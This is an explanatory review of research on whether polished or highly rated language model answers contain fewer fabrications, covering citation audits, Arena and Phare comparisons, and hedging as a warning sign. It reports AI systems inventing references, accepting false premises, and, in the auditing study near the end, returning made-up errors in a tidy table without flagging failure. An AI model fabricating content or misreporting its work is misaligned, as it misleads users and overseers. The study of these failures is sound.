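# Do better-looking language model answers contain fewer fabrications?

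## What do fabrication rate and perceived quality measure?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Much of what they write is true, but some of it is invented, such as a court case that never took place or a journal article that nobody wrote. Researchers usually call this hallucination. The same process produces the invented parts and the true ones, and both can read equally well, so it is unclear whether readers can learn anything about how much of an answer is real from how good it looks. Finding out requires measuring both how much of an answer is invented and how good it seems, and there is no standard way to measure either.

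### Hallucination and fabrication

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, uses "hallucination" for plausible-looking output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information, and distinguishes it from human misinformation because the system has no beliefs or intent to deceive. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish confident errors from expressions of uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. In an earlier survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication".

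Researchers also disagree about what an output must conflict with to count as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) judges outputs against the model's training data and the text it is given, and treats accuracy about the world as a separate matter. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, it is out of date but has not hallucinated under this definition. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) treats such definitions as different choices about which source counts as true. If a user supplies a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives, the reply that Holmes is fictional and has no address is correct about the world but contradicts the passage.

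"Hallucination" can serve as the broad term for false or unsupported output, with "fabrication" limited to content that a model invents. For example, citing an article that does not exist is both a hallucination and a fabrication, but citing a real article with the wrong year is only a hallucination.

The gap between the two can be large. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three chatbots for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as strokes and brain injuries. They switched off web search, so the models could rely only on their training, and told the models not to fabricate. Two specialists, who did not know which model had produced each reference, looked up all 300 and scored them from 0 to 3. A score of 1 meant a minor error such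 as a misspelt author, 2 a serious error such as the wrong journal, and 3 that the publication did not exist. Of the 300 references, 165 (55.0%) scored 1 or more and 85 (28.3%) scored 3. The other 80 faulty references were to real publications.

A clinician can track down a paper despite a misspelt name, and the paper is still evidence. A reference to a trial that never took place supports nothing. The distinction also changes how the models compare:

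| Model | Any inaccuracy | No such publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 have nearly equal hallucination rates but very different fabrication rates, although the difference in fabrication narrowly misses statistical significance after accounting for similarity among references from the same session (p = 0.069). Many of the fabricated references had plausible authors, recognisable journals, and coherent volume and page numbers. Fabricated references lacked a DOI or PubMed number more often than the rest (54.1% against 26.0%), but this sign is too weak to rely on, and three of them had a working identifier. Seifi and Seyfi ran each topic once per model, and their rates describe recall from memory. They expect a chatbot that searches a database before answering to do considerably better.

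### Answers, claims and citations

A fabrication rate is a fraction, so interpreting it requires knowing the denominator. Seifi and Seyfi counted citations. Other researchers count whole answers, marking an answer as bad if it contains at least one fabrication, or split answers into separate claims and count those. Splitting takes judgement, as an example from Bang and colleagues shows. Their sentence describes the Japanese Empress's flag as having a chrysanthemum design like that of another flag, but smaller and on a white square. They draw three claims from it (the chrysanthemum, the white background and the square shape). They leave out the size comparison, which would have made the denominator four.

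Suppose a chatbot gives two answers about the history of a lighthouse. The short answer makes 5 claims, 1 of them fabricated, and the long answer makes 30 claims, 3 of them fabricated. The long answer contains three times as many fabrications, but its rate per claim is 10%, compared with 20% for the short one. If we instead measure the share of answers that contain any fabrication, the two answers count the same because each contains at least one.

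Over many answers the tie breaks, and it breaks against the long ones. If each of *n* claims has the same independent chance *p* of being a fabrication, the chance that an answer contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the short style this comes to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, and for the long style to 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. (Real errors are not independent. A model tends to elaborate on its own earlier mistake, which bunches errors into fewer answers.)

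OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an example of this effect. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. Both figures come from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, so they don't describe ordinary use. Counting by response instead of by claim can even reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's chart of older models, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The second measure excludes minor errors, so differences in severity may explain some of the reversal.

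The lighthouse figures show that a longer answer can have fewer errors per claim, but not that longer answers usually do. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports the opposite pattern, with about 94.5% of claims correct in 100-word biographies and about 90.5% in biographies of around 500 words. The longer biographies therefore contained more errors both in total and per claim.

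### When a model declines to answer

A model may also reply that it does not know. Coverage is the share of questions it attempts, and selective risk is the share of those attempts that are wrong. Bang and colleagues measured both with 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia pages. The table compares two of the models they tested, both from 2024. The third and fourth rows are calculated from their published results.

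| Measure | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 43.2% | 95.9% |
| Selective risk | 26.8% | 45.2% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 17.0% | 91.3% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 31.6% | 52.6% |

Llama looks far more accurate on selective risk alone, but it declined more than half the questions and got fewer right overall. Declining hard questions removes them from the denominator, which makes the remaining answers look better. A fair comparison therefore needs a rule for skipped questions.

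The fourth row uses the same denominator as the "hallucination rate" of *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses, whereas most benchmarks reward guessing over declining. In September 2026, the very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on the public board of Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test. It declined about 99 of every 100 questions that it did not get right, but the rate does not measure how many it got right. A later version of the board listed Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%, while two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by another very small model at 8%.

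Kim and colleagues would count "I don't know" separately from both right and wrong answers. An admission of uncertainty warns the reader, while a confident error gives no sign that the answer needs checking.

The cleanest measure of fabrication comes from questions whose only correct response is to decline. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from a database of made-up facts and asked 35 models questions about the documents. Some were trap questions about people or things that the documents never mentioned, so any specific answer had to be invented. With 32,000 tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of one), the best model fabricated answers to 1.19% of the trap questions, the other leading models mostly to 5–7%, and the median model to about 25%. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that Roig could test fabricated answers to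 at least 10%.

These are rates per trap question, so the median does not mean that a quarter of ordinary answers are fabricated. Roig tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, available around the end of 2025, and not the leading commercial systems. But one result is relevant to any model. Being good at finding facts in a document did not guarantee that a model would avoid inventing missing ones. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about nine in ten ordinary single-document questions correctly, but GLM fabricated answers to 3.37% of the trap questions and Llama to 49.50%.

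### How good an answer seems

Perceived quality is how good an answer seems to the person judging it, whether or not it is true. The simplest way to measure it is to have readers rate each answer on a scale, such as 1 to 5. People use such scales differently, so one reader's 3 may be another's 4. Pairwise preference avoids this problem by having readers choose the better of two answers to the same question. However, this only ranks the answers, and the result looks the same whether a reader chose the more convincing of two fabricated answers or the clearer of two true ones.

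Trust questionnaires measure more directly whether a reader would believe or rely on what a system writes. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, built one with ten five-point items covering factual accuracy, sources, coherence, deceptive presentation and response to correction. The total runs from −1 to +1. In a test, 193 people made 386 evaluations after sessions designed to provoke hallucinations. They gave factual accuracy an average of 0.34, the traceability of sources 0.18, and honesty of presentation 0.09. These scores record impressions and cannot substitute for a fabrication rate, because nobody checked whether the answers were accurate, and Müller and colleagues state that they have not compared their scale with any objective measure of hallucination.

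The last common instrument is an automated judge, usually a second language model that grades the first. Automated judges are cheap and fast but biased; Roig cites work that identified twelve distinct biases in them. Benchmarks graded with rubrics also favor longer answers, which have more chances to satisfy rubric items. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1, but GPT-5.1's answers were nearly 50% longer. When OpenAI corrected for length, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7.

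Polish is the set of features that a writer can change without changing the facts, such as fluency, structure, tone and length. Length fits this definition least well, because a longer answer usually makes more claims, and only padding adds length without changing the facts. Perceived quality is broader than polish because readers also respond to content, including content that a model made up.

Fluency used to be a better sign of correctness than it is now. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), early language models often produced nonsense, which made their hallucinations easy to spot. Kim and colleagues observe that current models are fluent by default, so almost every output, right or wrong, seems plausible on the surface. Outputs still vary in structure, length and tone. Shao cautions that the persuasive power of a fluent, authoritative style is still an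 untested conjecture.

### Three meanings of "domain expertise"

People who say that fabrication depends on domain expertise may mean any of three things: how specialised the question is, what the asker claims to know, or what the person judging the answer actually knows. A question's specialisation is how narrow and technical it is. A claim such as "I am a neurologist" in a prompt might change the reply whether or not it is true. Specialisation and the asker's claims can affect what the model writes, while the reader's expertise affects how they judge it afterwards. The three don't always go together. A patient may ask a highly specialised question and be unable to judge the reply, and a specialist may ask an elementary one. In Seifi and Seyfi's study, the questions were highly specialised and the readers were experts, but those experts also looked up every reference, so the study cannot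 show what they would have noticed unaided.

### How polish and fabrication could be related

Better-looking answers might contain fewer fabrications, because developers often improve a model's prose and accuracy together, and a model with plenty of good material on a subject may write about it more smoothly and more truthfully. They might instead contain more, because an exact percentage or full citation, real or fabricated, makes an answer look thorough, and admitting ignorance makes an answer sound less confident. There may also be no relation, if models write equally well with or without good material.

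Polish and fabrication can also be correlated without either affecting the other. Suppose questions on popular subjects tend to get well-organised, accurate answers, while questions on obscure subjects tend to get clumsy answers with many fabrications. Across all the answers, the polished ones would contain fewer fabrications, even if tidying up an answer did nothing to make it more accurate. The subject's popularity would be a confounder, a third factor that affects both polish and fabrication. Polish would then be a useful clue when comparing answers across subjects, but it wouldn't help a reader choose between two answers to the same question.

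Confounders can also hide a link. If each model fabricates more when it writes longer answers, but the models that write the longest answers are the most accurate overall, data pooled across models may show no relation between length and fabrication.

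## Do answers that people rate higher contain fewer fabrications?

Answers that people rate higher do not reliably contain fewer fabrications. Several research groups have measured, for the same systems, how good answers seem and how much of their content is unsupported or invented. Their results range from a strong negative relation to a strong positive one, and the largest dataset, from 2026, shows a weak positive one. The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things as errors, and partly because some compared only three or four systems, which is too few to establish a trend.

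### Four search engines in 2023

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, which searched the web and then wrote answers with links to their sources. They sent each engine the same 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches such as "what does the x card mean in uno" to essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four paid annotators read the answers with the links removed and rated their fluency and helpfulness on five-point scales. They then opened the cited pages and checked whether each one supported the sentence that cited it.

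People rated the answers highly, with averages of 4.48 for fluency and 4.50 for helpfulness, which Liu and colleagues call perceived utility. But on average, only 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision), and only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall).

| Search engine | Citation precision | Perceived utility | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
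| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 | 58.7% |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 4.56 | 68.7% |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 | 67.6% |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 | 11.1% |

Liu and colleagues found that engines with more accurate citations tended to get lower ratings, and the highest-rated engine had the least accurate citations. The correlation between citation precision and perceived utility was −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation.

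However, this correlation is based on only four points, one per engine. If two unrelated, normally distributed quantities are measured on four systems, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of getting one at least as far from zero as *r* is therefore 1 − |*r*|. Here *r* is −0.955 before rounding, so *p* is about 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The standard 95% confidence interval, which is rough with so few points, runs from about −1.00 to +0.07. The data are therefore consistent with a nearly perfect inverse relation, a weak one, or none. The large number of queries doesn't help much, because it makes each engine's averages more precise without adding more engines. The highest and lowest average ratings also differ by only 0.28 of a point.

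Recall gives a weaker result, a correlation of about −0.53 with perceived utility (*p* = 0.47). The correlation is negative only because of YouChat, which rarely cited anything. Among the other three engines, recall and perceived utility rise together.

Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the inverse relation. A web page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its answer was unhelpful even though its citations were accurate. Bing Chat also had the highest score on BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording of two texts matches. It scored 44.1, while the others scored 22.3 to 30.0. The explanation fits Bing Chat better than the other systems. Perplexity.ai copied least of the four,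 yet its precision was slightly higher than NeevaAI's and much higher than YouChat's.

An unsupported citation is also not the same as a fabrication. One answer in the audit stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet that orbits another star. It cited a NASA page about the telescope confirming its first exoplanet, a different achievement. The source was real but did not support the claim. In other cases, a true sentence may have the wrong link. Liu and colleagues point out that they measured whether readers could verify the answers, not whether the answers were true.

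### Well-rated medical answers with invented references

A reference to a publication that does not exist is a clearer case of fabrication. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) checked for such references in chatbot answers about rosacea, a chronic inflammation of the facial skin. They took 20 questions about the disease from the question-and-answer site Quora and, in December 2025, put them to the free versions of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, without web search. A dermatologist scored each answer for overall quality, reliability and accuracy without knowing which chatbot had written it.

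The researchers also asked each chatbot, in a follow-up message, for full citations of the sources for its answer. A nursing specialist then searched PubMed and Google Scholar for all 298 references the chatbots supplied.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ChatGPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.55 |
| Reliability (8 to 40) | 25.60 | 31.45 | 31.95 |
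| Accuracy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.35 | 4.40 |
| Questions with no references | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| References supplied | 43 | 152 | 103 |
| Fabricated share of the references for a question | 12.5% for one question, none for five | 18.2% to 50.0% | 10.0% to 58.3% |

The dermatologist gave the lowest scores to Claude, which usually declined to name sources, and higher scores to the two chatbots that always named sources and invented more of them. The invented references cannot have raised those scores, because the chatbots supplied them only after writing the answers that the dermatologist rated. Readability doesn't explain the ranking either. DeepSeek had the highest quality score, but its answers were about as hard to read as Claude's, and ChatGPT's were much easier, by a standard formula based on sentence length and word complexity.

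The same dermatologist judged that the two chatbots that invented more references also gave more accurate medical information. The ratings may therefore have reflected the quality of the advice fairly well, but not whether the references were real. This evidence is limited because it comes from one rater and three chatbots, and the researchers did not calculate a correlation between the ratings and the fabrication rates. For each chatbot, they published only the range of fabrication rates across questions, not an overall rate.

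The same team got a different pattern in the same week in *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* (Uçar, Bostan and colleagues, 2026). They asked the same three chatbots 20 questions about scabies, a contagious skin disease caused by mites. DeepSeek got a perfect 5 for quality and accuracy on every answer, and Claude again got the lowest scores. But ChatGPT gave references for all 20 questions, and the checker found no hallucinated ones. DeepSeek gave hallucinated references for two questions, at rates of 16.7% and 20.0%. Claude gave no references for half the questions, and its hallucination rates for the others ranged from 0% to 25%.

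The scabies team used a looser definition, which also counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. Even so, ChatGPT invented no references for scabies, though it had invented as many as half of its references for some rosacea questions. Such a large difference between two sets of 20 questions suggests that neither set can reliably rank the chatbots.

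The scabies study also leaves the direction of the relation unclear. On the nine questions for which all three chatbots gave references, Claude, the lowest-rated chatbot, ranked worst for hallucinated references, which is the opposite of the rosacea pattern. But in their abstract, the researchers report higher rates for DeepSeek, which contradicts this ranking.

### Good explanations and accurate content

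*An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) gives slightly better evidence because it covers more models. It uses 22 tasks from life cycle assessment (LCA), which estimates a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. Seventeen practitioners wrote 168 reviews of answers from 11 models, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated accuracy and quality of explanation as 1 (poor), 2 (average), 3 (good) or 4 (expert or better than human).

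The reviewers found inaccurate or misleading information in 37% of the responses, but their ratings were mostly between "average" and "good". The models' mean scores ranged from 2.11 to 2.83 for accuracy and from 2.13 to 3.17 for explanation. Reviewers found inaccurate or misleading information in 55.5% of the responses from Google's Gemma 3, the second-worst result, but gave its explanations an average score of 2.67, about the same as the typical model's.

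Models that scored higher for explanation also tended to score higher for accuracy. The correlation between the published averages is about 0.52, but with only 11 models this could be chance (*p* ≈ 0.10). It falls to about 0.45 without DeepSeek-R1, whose private reasoning confused reviewers because the review screen didn't separate it from the answer. The same person gave both scores to an answer, so a good general impression could also have raised both.

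The citation results differ from the accuracy scores. Some tasks asked for supporting references, and reviewers marked each one as correct and relevant, nonexistent, real but irrelevant, or impossible to access. Donaldson and colleagues report hallucination rates of up to 40%. Their formula divides the number of *correct* citations by the total, which would make 40% the share of citations that were correct. But they treat a high rate as bad and describe the models with no hallucinated citations as having the lowest rates, so the formula is probably a mistake. The 40% may also include real but irrelevant sources, in which case the share of fabricated citations would be lower.

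Reviewers marked none of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's citations as hallucinated, yet its accuracy score of 2.25 tied for second-lowest. As with the rosacea questions, the reliability of a model's references was a poor indicator of how accurate the rest of its answer was. Because the number of citations was small, Donaldson and colleagues conclude only that the true hallucination rate for the models with no hallucinated citations is probably below about 10%.

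### Popular models

The largest source of data on which answers people prefer is Arena (earlier Chatbot Arena), a website where users ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to give each model a rating, like a chess player's Elo rating. Researchers can check whether models with higher ratings do better on tests of factual reliability.

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, did so with 17 models. They work at Giskard, which sells AI testing, so it has a commercial interest in finding that popular models are unreliable. Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public investment bank Bpifrance helped fund the project. Giskard has published its code and a public set of questions, so others can check the results.

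Phare tests several kinds of hallucination in English, French and Spanish. Some questions ask for ordinary facts, and others contain a false premise, often taken from a satirical news site. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. No country had such a plan, but one model replied that Italy would send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement called "Colère" (anger) between the two countries' leaders. A third group of questions tests whether a model rejects conspiracy theories, urban legends and pseudoscience, and a fourth tests whether it invents missing details when using other software.

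Higher-rated models did not generally do better. Le Jeune and colleagues found weak negative correlations between Arena ratings and scores on false premises, debunking and software use, which they plotted without giving coefficients. In the company blog post *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) drew a stronger conclusion from the results, that optimising for user experience can reduce accuracy. But the test compared finished models and did not examine how developers had optimised them. Dora also presents the reply about the Italian troops as one users would probably rate highly, but gives no user ratings for it.

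A later version of the benchmark, which added reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, gave a different result. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reported that the Arena rating was now a "strong predictor" of resistance to hallucination, with higher-rated models tending to be more factual. However, the rating had almost no link to how well models handled false premises. Berenstein suggests that people prefer models that do not contradict them, which would reward going along with a false premise. This fits the results, but Phare did not test it. The post gives no coefficients, and its opening summary lists misinformation among the areas where more capable models do better, which conflicts with its later statement about false premises.

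In 2026 Arena checked the facts in answers its users had voted on. It sampled about 130,000 pairs of answers from its text comparisons and 40,000 from comparisons in which the models could search the web. Software extracted more than 2 million claims that a web search could confirm or refute, such as a politician's age or the default setting of a programming function. AI agents then searched for evidence and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Overall, 87% of the claims in the text comparisons and 89% in the search comparisons were true.

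Across models, Arena found a "weak positive correlation" between preference and factuality. It described the two as "largely orthogonal", meaning that a model's preference score is a poor predictor of its factuality. Anthropic's models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual. Preference scores had risen over time for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI had also steadily improved factuality.

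Arena also publishes a combined ranking, in which factuality has a default weight of 25%. Most of the models ranked highest for preference lose points as that weight increases. This would happen with any two weakly related measures, because the models that rank highest on one are unlikely to rank equally high on the other. The drop therefore doesn't show that pleasing users makes models less accurate.

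These results suggest that Phare's first, negative correlations do not describe popular models in general. Arena's data are far larger and come from questions that people really asked, while many of Phare's questions were traps. However, the two measure somewhat different things. Arena counts all false claims, including outdated facts and simple mistakes as well as fabrications. A false premise gives a model a direct opportunity to invent something, and Berenstein found almost no advantage for popular models in such cases.

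### Asking for shorter answers

One experiment in Phare tests what happens when the same model presents its answer differently, which comparisons between models can't show. Le Jeune and colleagues asked each model the false-premise questions with neutral instructions, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and again with instructions to be brief, such as "Answer the question briefly". They used several wordings of each so that the result would not depend on a single phrase.

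When told to be brief, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse at resisting the false premise, with drops of up to 20%. Dora proposes that this is because a good rebuttal takes more words. A model correcting the question about the Italian troops has to point out that there is no such plan and perhaps explain where the story came from, while a model that goes along with the premise only has to name a country.

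Three language models graded the answers by majority vote. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, which could have produced the result without any change in accuracy. To check for this bias, Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed 50 graded answers written under the brief instructions and 50 under the neutral ones, and found three grading errors in each group. This makes a large bias unlikely, but 50 answers per group are too few to rule out a small one.

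The result seems to conflict with the finding in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that longer biographies contained a larger share of false claims. This may be because a longer biography needs more facts about the person, and the model may run out of ones it knows, while a longer reply to a misleading question has room for a correction. Readers therefore can't judge from length how likely an answer is to contain fabrications without also considering the question.

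### From models to single answers

A reader usually has one answer to judge, and a comparison of models may not apply to it. In the search-engine audit, the relationship between perceived utility and citation precision depends on how the same answers are grouped. Across the four engines, those with higher perceived utility tended to have lower citation precision. But Liu and colleagues also published averages for 12 types of query, and across these, utility and precision rise together, with a correlation of about +0.74. Factual questions that a Wikipedia paragraph could answer briefly scored 4.62 for utility and 81.5% for precision, while the All Souls essay questions scored 4.38 and 67.8%. Difficulty may confound the comparison across query types, because easy questions tend to get answers that are both more helpful and better supported.

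Arena's data are closer to what a reader would need, because they contain votes and checked claims for two answers to the same question. However, the correlation Arena reports is between models' average scores, so it does not show how often voters chose the answer with the smaller share of false claims.

Voters often have no factual difference to notice between two answers. In 24% of the text comparisons, neither answer made a checkable claim. Answers in the text comparisons averaged five claims, of which 87% were true. If every answer made exactly five claims and errors were independent, about half of the answers (0.87^5) would contain no false claim, and in about a quarter of pairs neither answer would contain one. Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, which would make error-free answers more common. In all these cases, people must choose on other grounds, such as clarity, tone or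 completeness. Votes could therefore be only weakly linked to the accuracy of single answers even if voters noticed every error.

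## Does the wording of an answer show that it is made up?

The wording of an answer is a weak guide to whether it is made up. Language models' wrong answers contain hedging more often than their right ones, but most contain none, and invented details can have the same format as real ones. An answer's length and stated confidence also help somewhat, but usually not enough to judge a single answer. Most of the research counts wrong answers of every kind, because it is easier to check whether an answer is wrong than whether it is made up.

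### Hedging

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, studied the hedges that models produce without being asked to. They tested five open-weight models (Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4) on 142 factual questions from existing benchmarks. They wrote a second version of each question that did not name the person or thing it was about. For example, a question asking which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer stayed the same, so the researchers could compare the two versions. A sensible reply to the second version is to ask which chief the user means, so a model that names a tribe is guessing.

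The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they scored any replies. Two of the researchers shared the scoring of the 1,420 replies. They marked each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and graded its wording as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely").

The models answered 98.3% of the complete questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. When the key detail was missing, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time, and 52.0% of the answers they did give were wrong. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. The published percentages imply these counts:

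| Wording | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |
| All attempted answers | 518 | 651 | 44.3% |

Hedged answers were therefore worth checking, but unhedged answers were often wrong too. Ignoring every hedged answer would have lowered the error rate only from 44.3% to 40.2%, and would have discarded 72 right answers along with the 128 wrong ones.

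The 64.0% and 40.2% figures also depend on how hard the questions were. If a model got only 10% of its answers wrong but hedged right and wrong answers at the same rates as in this study, about 20% of its hedged answers would be wrong, compared with about 9% of its unhedged ones. Hedged answers would still be about twice as likely to be wrong, but most of them would be right.

A common measure that does not depend on the error rate is AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. Ties count as half, so a useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For a yes-or-no signal such as hedging, we can work it out by hand. Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random:

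- The chance that only the wrong one has a hedge is 0.247 × 0.889, or about 0.220.
- The chance of a tie, where both or neither have a hedge, is about 0.697, and half of that is 0.348.

Adding these gives about 0.57. The sum simplifies to 0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111)/2, so the AUROC depends only on the gap between the two hedging rates. Sadi and colleagues reported 0.56 using all three grades of wording. Their figure is slightly lower because assertive words such as "definitely" were, if anything, a little more common in wrong answers, though only about 2% of wrong answers used them.

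Hedges did not show which answers were guesses either. Wrong answers contained a hedge 27.3% of the time when the question was incomplete and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27). Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated what the model had assumed or noted that something was missing. The published percentages imply that about 49% of unhedged answers to incomplete questions were wrong.

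The study has several limits. It used only 142 questions, and 14 of them referred to multiple-choice options the models never saw. The researchers turned reasoning off or used its lowest setting, and they told the models to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. They tested no closed commercial models. Their "qualified" grade also included mild hedges such as "likely", so some of the 75.3% contained a sign of doubt.

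The scoring needed corrections too. Both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so the researchers later used an AI model to help relabel 247 replies as abstentions. They released the original label of each one so that others can check the changes. The raters also agreed poorly about wording at first (a kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but they agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again.

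*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found a similar pattern in the reasoning that models wrote while classifying classroom conversations. Words such as "might" and "could" and phrases such as "I think" were more common in incorrect reasoning. This wording helped a classifier detect errors, but many chatbots do not show users their full reasoning.

Readers might also trust a claim hedged with "probably" more than one hedged with "perhaps". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each phrase reflects a stable level of confidence. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 sets of questions and instructed them to hedge when uncertain. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and checking how often these contradicted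 the sentence.

For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence on one part of a dataset predicted its confidence on the rest with an average error of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different dataset, the error rose to 0.26. For most models, phrases ranked in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So the presence of a hedge may be informative, but a reader can learn little from its exact wording. Their measure also concerns confidence rather than truth, and a model can give the same false answer every time.

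Kim and colleagues studied such persistent errors in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They call a question a "confabulation" if the model gets it wrong however it is worded and never expresses uncertainty. Confabulations made up 36% of the questions the models got wrong. When they added a version of the prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know", the share fell to 4%. A question left the category if the model expressed doubt even once across many versions, so the drop exaggerates how often a user would see that doubt.

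On average, seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed about half of the confabulations that remained. Methods that relied on a model's wording performed worst, and methods that used its internal activity, which readers cannot see, performed better.

### Structure and detail

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) give an example of invented content in a careful format. They planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "improvements" changed to "deteriorations") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain"). They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

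| Papers per request | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 6 |
| 3 or 7 | 18 of 30 |
| 8 | 4 of 144 |

In the batches of eight, Gemini reported made-up errors, such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which imitated the style of the planted phrases but appeared in none of the papers. It listed each in the table format that the researchers had requested, with a page number, the supposed original text and an explanation. Parekh and colleagues concluded that the form of these reports did not distinguish them from the genuine findings in the smaller batches.

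They describe this as a failure under a heavy workload, but their own results make that doubtful. Gemini found 15 of the 21 errors planted in a batch of seven papers, only one paper fewer than in the batches that failed. Gemini also had to fetch the papers from web addresses, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to retrieve some of them, which seems a more likely explanation than one extra paper. They tested only one model and ran each condition once, so the results do not show how often this happens. Whatever the cause, Gemini returned a complete-looking table and never reported a problem.

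Precise details can reveal a fabrication to a reader who has the source. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes answers about scholarly articles that cited page 13 of a 10-page article and table 19 of an article with only four tables. These mistakes can't be detected from the answers alone. An invented reference to page 7 of the 10-page article would look just as precise, and the reader would have to read that page to discover the fabrication.

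An answer can also mix real and invented details. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) reports using Anthropic's Fable 5 to help prepare the paper. The model presented accurate tables from the experiment's result files alongside three false claims about the paper and its design, with no obvious difference in tone. Sánchez noticed because the claims didn't match the experiment's design. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that accurate numbers in one part of an answer don't guarantee that the explanation beside them is true.

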